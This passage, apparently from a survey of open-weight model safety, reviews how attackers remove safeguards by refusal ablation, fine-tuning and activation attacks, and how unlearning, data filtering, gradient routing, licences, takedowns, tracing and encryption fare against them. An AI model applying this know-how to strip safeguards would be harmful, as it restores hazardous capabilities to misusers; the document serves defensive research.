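Most tests compare a model before and after an attack, so they treat a safeguard that fails after 50 steps the same as one that fails after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, evaluate the model every 100 steps of a 500-step attack and combine the results:

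tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Safety is measured as the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three ordinary tests. The reported scores are effectively averages over the attack.

They multiply safety and capability at each moment and then average the results, because a model has to be safe and useful at the same time. Suppose a model is safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Safety and capability each average 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25, while multiplying at each moment and then averaging gives zero.

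TAR came last of the 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the paper's text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. The safety score means that the model answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer, rather than simply lacking the knowledge.

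The model trained with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the one with circuit breakers scored 0.297, against 0.316 for an undefended model. These differences are too small to show that either defence helps or hurts. Each test had only 100 questions, and the undefended model was Llama 3.1, while the defended ones were Llama 3. A small Phi-3 model with no special defence scored highest, at 0.358.

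### Why resistance to one attack doesn't carry over

Tamper-resistant training changes how a model responds to gradient-based fine-tuning of its released weights. Ablation changes the weights in a single edit calculated from the model's activations, rather than through a series of gradient steps, so defenses that obstruct fine-tuning won't necessarily affect it.

Protection against ablation doesn't carry over to fine-tuning either. ART didn't hinder fine-tuning, and in tests by Hossain and colleagues, ReFAT and circuit breakers didn't make Llama 3 8B noticeably safer under fine-tuning, though each had protected some models against ablation.

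A model that withstood both attacks could still be vulnerable to others. Casper and colleagues list several changes that can weaken a model's safeguards, including removing some of its weights, merging it with another model and storing its weights at lower precision. They report that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against attackers who make these changes deliberately.

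## Removing the knowledge instead of the willingness

Most of the defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to keep attackers from using it. A developer can instead try to release a model that doesn't have the knowledge.

Ablating refusal can't supply missing knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues score a model by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and could answer 70% of the questions correctly. It scores 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and ablating all its refusals raises the score to 0.70. If the model knew nothing about the subject, the same ablation would raise its score only to 0.25, the score for guessing. To get more than guesses, an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on relevant text or putting that text in the prompt.

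A low test score isn't enough to show that a model lacks the knowledge, since models treated with ELM and TAR also scored low before fine-tuning restored the knowledge.

### Unlearning

A common unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers introduced in 2024 together with the WMDP questions, the multiple-choice test that Dombrowski and colleagues used. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. In the notation of Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, slightly simplified, it minimises

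loss = ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the activation there before unlearning. The vector u is a random unit vector, fixed at the start, and c sets how far along u the activations should go. α weights the second term, which penalises any change on ordinary text.

Suppose u is (0.8, −0.6) and c is 10, so the target is (8, −6). A hazardous passage with the activation (3, 4) contributes (3 − 8)² + (4 + 6)² = 125 to the loss. Training moves the activations for all hazardous passages towards (8, −6). The later layers then receive nearly the same input whichever hazardous passage the model is reading, so they can't respond to its content.

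In the version that Jin and colleagues use, training changes only parts of a few early layers, so the later layers may still contain what they learned about the subject. If they do, an attacker would only have to undo the scrambling.

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo unlearning by accident. Jin and colleagues applied RMU to a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion weights, which lowered its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science material removed. Accuracy returned to 78.3%, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

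### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest test of unlearning under tampering. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model from each training run. Adding one published TAR model gave them 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

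To choose the best version from each method, they computed

unlearning score = (loss of hazardous accuracy − loss of general ability) ÷ (original hazardous accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means the model can only guess about hazardous biology and has lost no other ability. RMU lowered hazardous accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.06, so its score is (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45 = 0.84.

The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions for the best version of each method except TAR, whose results appear earlier. Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and ordinary text well. ELM and PB&J are also unlearning methods, and representation rerouting is the method behind circuit breakers.

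| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
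| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Tampering restored most of the lost accuracy in every row, even though most of these methods look successful when tested with prompts alone. ELM, which had the second-highest unlearning score, returned to the original model's accuracy.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, which was enough to recover more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step on a batch of 64 examples recovered more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted all but one of the fine-tuning attacks, but it made the model less fluent, as described earlier.

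A developer can't test a model against prompts that nobody has invented yet, so Che and colleagues also checked whether tampering could indicate how a model would fare against them. Models that gave way to attacks on their activations also tended to give way to the five prompt attacks, as did models that gave way to weight deletion or to fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst prompt attack raised its correlation with the true outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

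Fine-tuning on biology papers was a poorer predictor but gave a useful upper estimate. The better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own attacks, and most of the team didn't know their details. Correlations were weaker for these attacks, though the effects of harmless fine-tuning and weight deletion still predicted their success. The upper estimate held for 60 of the 65 models. All 65 derive from the same Llama model, so the relationship may differ for other models.

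### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who filters the training data doesn't have to remove the knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main test of data filtering against tampering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialised text. The models differed in how much text about biological threats the researchers had removed from the training data.

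The filter has two stages, because running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computation. The first stage looks for terms on a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier separates the remaining documents into hazardous ones and harmless ones that use the same vocabulary. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, and filtering everything took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

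The stronger version of the filter did not use the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, over 8% of the total. The weaker version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens and used the classifier only in the final phase, where the classifier cut the share of discarded documents from 9.4% to 5.0%.

A model can score far above chance on the WMDP biology questions without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a second set of 1,076 questions without showing the options, and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

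Before any tampering, filtering worked about as well as circuit breakers, which O'Brien and colleagues trained into an unfiltered model to disrupt its processing of hazardous biology. Circuit breakers lowered scores more on multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more, to close to chance, when the model couldn't see the options. Neither approach did much harm to general ability, and the filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of non-biological knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

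O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same papers that had supplied the blocklist, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

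Disturbing the activations was surprisingly effective against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models weren't shown the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. An attack of this kind can bring out knowledge that a model has, but it can do little if the knowledge is missing.

None of these models had instruction training, so they had no trained refusals to ablate. The claim that an attacker gains nothing by ablating a model that lacks the knowledge therefore rests on how the attack works and on these related results.

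### What 10,000 steps are worth

O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent.

Suitable training text could cost far more. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, and they are only harmless stand-ins. A collection of dangerous material would probably require more expertise. Nobody has measured how the quality of such a collection affects the attack. The attacker doesn't need one if the model has only been put through unlearning, because training on unrelated text can be enough.

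Filtering looks much weaker in *DETER*, a study of smaller models by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), which used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine and trained a model with about 1 billion weights on the rest. That model then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as a model trained on all the text.

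This result isn't directly comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Predicting medical articles depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up faster than the facts it needs for an exam. Glarou and Jaggi also gave each attack the training schedule that worked best against its target model. Still, the result shows that a filter's apparent strength depends heavily on what the attacker has to recover.

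They also found a way to strengthen it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the wrong direction on some of the medical text that the filter had removed:

new θ = θ + cη × (gradient of the prediction error on medical text)

Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it makes the model worse at medicine, and the multiplier c makes these steps a few times larger than the usual step size η. When this method was combined with filtering, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. For a model with 113 million weights, the attacker needed only 3 times as many, so the benefit grew with model size. The model's predictions on general text were hardly worse, though it lost some ability on biology questions. Even so, 2 million tokens is a small amount of text, and the result covers only medicine.

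Another refinement is to remove single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a harmless document may contain a few hazardous sentences, and that much of a hazardous document may be useful. They also used medicine as the test subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two medical exams without a noticeable loss on other subjects.

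They express the effect as wasted computation. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. However, these figures measure the model before an attack and don't show that an attacker must repeat the missing training. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, a token-filtered model with 1 billion weights caught up after 0.23 million tokens.

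### Where filtering falls short

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked each one with and without the paper's abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. If a search tool can find such text, the attacker could also read it directly, which limits how much the model adds. But a capable model might still help by explaining the text or combining several sources, and these questions didn't test that.

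Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely stopped it from using abstracts supplied with the questions. The combination was also the most robust across the attacks tested. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, using altered versions of the hazardous papers. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

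Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective for gpt-oss and suggest that the outcome may depend on how a developer implements it. Comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much text they removed.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who wants to lose less useful text has to let more hazardous text through. It is unclear how much that matters for the largest models, which learn more from each example and so could learn more from a few missed documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but those models were far smaller than current ones, so the trend may not continue.

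Filtering works better for technical knowledge than for attitudes such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that a fact about a virus is precise and comes from few documents. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request, so removing examples doesn't remove the ability.

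Filtering and refusal training seem to be compatible, at least for technical subjects. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, even though recognising which questions to refuse might seem to require some knowledge of the subject.

Hacking is a harder case than biological weapons because so much of the knowledge has ordinary uses. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and good programmers need some of that skill. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without weakening defensive work.

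### Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted

Refusal is easy to remove because it is localized. If hazardous knowledge were also localized, the developer could delete it before releasing the model.

Gradient routing tries to create this arrangement during training by controlling which weights learn from which text. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few of the model's weights for the hazardous subject and treat each piece of training text according to its label:

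| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The second row teaches the model to handle ordinary text without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove the models' knowledge of biology. They then counted how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to predict biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. A model treated with RMU needed 50 steps. One trained without biology articles needed 325, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 350. A model trained with selective gradient masking also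 needed 350, without discarding those neighbouring subjects, but it took about 5% more computation to reach the same quality on general text.

The main advantage of this method over filtering is that it tolerates labelling errors. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

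Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. They added four modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. By switching modules on and off, a developer can get many versions of a model from one training run, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the sensitive modules before an open-weight release.

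Models with 50 million to 5 billion weights behaved much like filtered ones, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. With half of the labels missing, the modules again did better than filtering. But the model retained much of its ability on the removed subjects, predicting text on them as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. The filtered model matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, and they haven't tested how later instruction training affects the modules.

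All these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues developed a method called REX for existing mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to each layer and trains them on hazardous text, while training the original experts only on ordinary text. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

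On the Qwen3.5 model, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology only from 83.2% to 62.9%, leaving much of the knowledge in place. RMU lowered that accuracy to 32.4%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

The next table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions before and after the harmless fine-tuning described earlier.

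| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned before deleting the experts | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the developer fine-tunes the complete model and then deletes the experts. The row above is closer to what happens when someone downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it. In that test, the model regained about 60% of the accuracy it had lost. This is better than RMU alone, but the recovery suggests that REX hides a good deal of knowledge without removing it. An attacker who fine-tuned on hazardous text would probably recover more.

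*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing during post-training to models with up to 32 billion weights, whereas earlier experiments had stopped at 5 billion. The paper uses it to isolate unwanted behaviours, but hazardous knowledge that a model learned in pre-training may be harder to isolate.

A developer who keeps the deleted part for trusted users also has to guard it. When Jin and colleagues put the deleted experts back into the cleaned Qwen model, its accuracy on hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training.

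## Licences, hosting rules and partial release

Besides training, developers try to control open-weight models by attaching legal terms to the weights, relying on hosting platforms to take down versions with the safeguards removed, or withholding part of the model.

In this section, a private licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use, change and pass on a model, and a state licence is a government's permission to release the model.

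A private licence may give the developer a legal claim against someone who breaks its terms, but anyone who has the weights can still ablate refusal. A state licence can do more, but only before release, when the government can keep the weights private by refusing permission. After release, the government can punish people for using or sharing the model, but withdrawing permission doesn't delete their copies.

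*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes a US government proposal to combine private licensing with government oversight, in which an agency would review and approve a model's licence before the developer publishes the weights.

### What the licences allow

Most open-weight models come with few restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, which were written for ordinary software. Only 21% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

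The table gives the terms for some well-known models. Most of the details come from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used these models and listed their licences. The gpt-oss licence comes from *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

| Model | Licence | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
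| Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B and 32B | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence, but Alibaba has a separate usage policy |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen Research License | Non-commercial use only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Community License | Acceptable-use policy included in the licence |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma Terms of Use | Prohibited-use policy |

Licence terms can differ within a model family, as with Qwen, and can change with each release. Chae and colleagues found that some DeepSeek models were under the company's own licence, which lists restricted uses, while others were under the MIT licence.

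Permissive licences allow people to remove a model's safeguards, because they let anyone modify the model and share the result. Some use policies forbid this. Google's policy for Gemma prohibits attempts to circumvent safety filters, and Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits removing safety measures.

A developer can't easily combine such a ban with a permissive licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without requiring users to accept anything, and it sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate use policy conflicts with these rights and that the licence often overrides it. Alibaba's use policy for Qwen is also not mentioned in the licence or the model cards.

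A ban on removing safeguards can also hinder research, since testing a defence usually means trying to break it. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers' terms obstruct good-faith safety testing, and that these developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who do it.

### Who has to obey them

A developer could try to enforce its terms through copyright or through contract. Copyright would be more powerful because it binds even people who never agreed to the terms. If Meta owned a copyright in the Llama weights, anyone who copied them outside the licence could be infringing it, even if they got the file from someone else. But copyright normally requires a human author, and a training program computes the weights. Henderson and Lemley think weights probably don't qualify, though the courts haven't settled the question.

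A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If someone accepts Meta's terms, downloads a Llama model, removes its refusals and uploads the result, Meta may have a claim against that person. But someone who downloads the modified copy may never have agreed to Meta's terms, so Meta would have little basis for a claim against them if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

Even the first claim is uncertain. US courts are often sceptical of terms that a website only links to, so a developer is better off making users accept the terms before downloading. Some courts also won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect.

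When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, developers had suspended some accounts but had never sued to enforce their terms, and they don't appear to have done so since. They had clear opportunities, because the licences of openly available image generators almost always ban sexual images of people without their consent, and many users made such images anyway. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models, but that case relied on state business law rather than a model licence.

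*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives another example of weak enforcement. People allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Licences work better against organisations with money and a reputation to protect, such as a company that builds a product on Llama or a cloud provider that offers the model to customers. These organisations are also easy to identify and have probably accepted the terms. Meta's terms cover modified versions too, so they may keep a Llama model with its safeguards removed off a large cloud service, but they are much less likely to stop someone running it at home.

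Restrictions also tend to disappear as people pass models on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where developers used a model in an application, the application's permissive licence dropped restrictions that had applied to the model.

Even light licence conditions are often ignored. Permissive licences require little more than including the licence text and a copyright notice with each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organisations had labelled as permissively licensed, and only 7 included both.

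*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises rights holders to back a restrictive licence with a contract or with gated access, where users must get approval before downloading. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors legally responsible for foreseeable harm. That would avoid the copyright problem, but it wouldn't reach people who share stripped models anonymously and for free.

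### Stripped models on Hugging Face

A hosting platform can enforce its rules without going to court because it decides which files to offer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main points of control left after release.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, on the news site Transformer). By late November, the platform had about 3.27 million public models (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The July count of tagged models is about 0.2% of that total.

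That count is a rough guide to how many stripped models there are. A tag doesn't prove that a model will comply with harmful requests, and several entries may be versions of the same model. The count also excludes stripped models without a tag.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model altered only to stop refusing requests, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those purposes.

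In early October the platform removed a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The uploader had explicitly marketed the stripped version for offensive hacking. Another stripped version from the same uploader remained available to users who accepted certain conditions, and other models advertised for hacking also stayed up. The platform didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one and not the rest.

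If a platform decided which models to remove based on their marketing, uploaders could avoid removal by changing a model's description but not its weights. A rule based on tests of the model's behaviour would be harder to get around, but the platform would have to test a very large number of models. It would also have to decide what to do about models whose safeguards were stripped out for research.

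The platform responded more clearly to malware, disabling five models whose files hid malicious code. Users had already downloaded them 2,428 times, though, and a copy of one was still available on another site. The uploader of two of the models had called them "uncensored", so people who look for models with their safeguards removed can put their own computers at risk.

Takedowns still deter casual users who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face gives control of takedown decisions there to a company that publishes its own open-weight models.

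### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act exempts many openly licensed models from some documentation duties, but not models that it classes as posing systemic risk. Developers of those models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties.

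The threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ computing operations in training, which leaves out some capable models. If the H100 chips that trained the larger gpt-oss model averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, its 2.1 million chip-hours would come to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

or less than a third of the threshold.

Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. For gpt-oss, that much computation would cost over $1 million at the price assumed earlier, whereas ablation costs a few dollars. Under this test, a person who removes a model's safeguards by ablation would almost never count as its new developer, even if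 the change made the model considerably more dangerous.

The United States doesn't require a federal licence to release an open-weight model. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary security reviews of advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reports that the resulting guidelines apply only to closed US models with leading hacking abilities and exempt open-weight ones. Developers can't withdraw the exempt models if a problem appears after release.

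The review is nominally voluntary, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. In October the government still hadn't published the framework, and it was unclear exactly which models it covered.

The US government has also used export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Mills describes as the first direct use of such controls on model weights. Those models were closed, so access to their weights could still be controlled. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can help only at the right chokepoints.

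California requires developers to disclose safety risks for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Another California law, on labelling AI-generated content, requires developers to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled a model's ability to label its output. The licensee must then stop using the model. The developer of an open-weight model may never find out about such a change.

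China's main rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that these rules mostly concern content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The rules regulate services offered to the public, so they have less bearing on someone who privately runs a model with its safeguards removed.

A more recent framework from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, deals with open models directly. It calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of downloaded models. Tse and colleagues describe these as recommendations, so they carry less force than the 2023 rules.

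Ordinary criminal law still applies to what people do with a model, wherever they live. Someone who uses a stripped model to break into a computer commits the same crime as someone who uses other software.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

To enforce a licence, a developer first has to show that the uploaded model was derived from its own. The uploader may have renamed the model and removed the original terms, but the weights usually still resemble those of the original.

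Ablation leaves an especially strong resemblance. Suppose a model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and a weight matrix writes equally to all of them. Removing one direction changes the matrix so little that the cosine similarity between its old and new weights is

√(1 − 1/4,096) ≈ 0.9999

For two models trained separately from random starting weights, the figure would normally be close to zero.

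Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little compute. A developer looking for copies of a single model on Hugging Face would need about 3.3 million comparisons, one per public model, but could skip many models whose size or design doesn't match. Mapping how all the models are related is much harder because there are trillions of possible pairs.

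A platform could use these tracing methods to check new uploads, restore missing licence terms, and find other copies of a model it has already removed. Tracing would show where a model came from but not whether it still refuses harmful requests, so the platform would need to test that separately. The results can also be wrong, which matters if a match leads to a takedown or a lawsuit.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can exploit several gaps in current tracing methods. These methods mostly assume one parent per model, so they don't handle models made by merging several others. They also struggle with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate another's output and may share none of its weights. And they can't find a model kept on a private computer.

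Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on how the software picks each token, so a user can switch them off. Others are built into the weights, but fine-tuning, merging, or storing the weights at lower precision can make them undetectable. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely used model families and found no mention of watermarking or ancestry tracing.

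### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted testers, then perhaps to customers through a hosted service, and publishes the weights last. Each step can reveal problems while the developer can still fix them or stop.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concerns about dangerous uses. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, and broader hosted access followed. The company published the full weights once its safety evaluations were complete, according to Tse and colleagues, whose report Z.AI co-wrote.

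The staged release let defenders examine the model early, but it didn't protect the published weights. Z.AI announced the release plan in mid-August, and by early October Hugging Face was removing a version with its safeguards stripped out that was marketed for hacking.

A developer can also choose a partial release, in which only approved users can download the weights. Each of these users has full access to the model's internals, and a single leak can make the weights available to anyone. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, and a copy was circulating publicly within about a week.

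A developer that delays release loses users and outside contributions while competitors release freely. No developer of the ten model families mentioned above reported staged release as a safeguard, though Casper and colleagues note that developers may use methods they don't report.

### Keeping some layers on a server

In a split deployment, the user's computer might run the first and last layers while the developer's server runs the middle ones:

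text → early layers (user) → middle layers (server) → late layers (user) → next token

The server can refuse service, limit the number of requests and watch for misuse, much as it could with a hosted model.

Holding back some layers doesn't necessarily prevent ablation. Kuo and colleagues disabled most refusals in an undefended Llama model by ablating one well-chosen layer. If the released layers include that one, the user can ablate it and send the altered activations to the server. The server could check incoming activations for signs of a harmful request, but the user could try to alter them to hide those signs.

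An attacker can also try to rebuild the missing layers. The user's computer handles their inputs and outputs, so the attacker can record many input-output pairs and train substitute layers to reproduce them. The server can make this harder by limiting requests, but legitimate users need many requests too. The position of the split may also matter, but according to Casper and colleagues, researchers haven't yet measured this for large language models.

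The main drawback for users is delay, because every token requires a round trip to the server. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a 400-token reply takes 20 seconds longer. Bandwidth is a smaller problem, because the residual stream in gpt-oss has 2,880 numbers per token, or under 6 kilobytes at two bytes each.

Users also lose much of what makes open-weight models attractive. They can't run a split model offline, and the developer receives activations that may reveal what users wrote. The developer has to keep paying for servers, and if it shuts them down, the model stops working.

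### Secure hardware and encryption

Hardware locking ties a model to approved chips, which check that they are allowed to run it. In one version, the developer distributes encrypted weights and the chip decrypts them internally. The computer's owner can use the model but can't read or change its weights or activations, so they can't estimate a refusal direction or fine-tune the model.

Hardware locking is only as secure as the chip. The weights have to be readable somewhere inside the hardware for it to compute with them, and an attacker who owns the machine has unlimited time to look for a flaw or tamper with its circuits. A single successful attack would let them release an unprotected copy. Users also need specialised hardware, which smaller organisations may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful only in niche applications.

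Homomorphic encryption avoids decrypting the weights at all. It allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. A toy example encrypts a number x as 3ˣ. Multiplying the encrypted forms of 2 and 4 gives

3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶

which is the encrypted form of 6, so the computer has added the numbers without decrypting them. This toy code is easy to break, but real schemes use the same idea with secure mathematics.

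A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the key needed to encrypt requests for it. Users would run the model on their own computers, but the developer would have to encrypt each request first and could refuse. An attacker who read the activations would see only encrypted numbers. The attacker could still collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which takes far more work than ablation.

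Model size is the obstacle, because current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights and the larger gpt-oss model has over a thousand times as many. Tse and colleagues also report that neither encrypted weights nor chip-controlled keys have been shown to work for the most advanced models.

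## How much danger a stripped model adds

A stripped model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what search engines, hosted models and other open-weight models already allow. This risk is small if people can already get equally useful help elsewhere.

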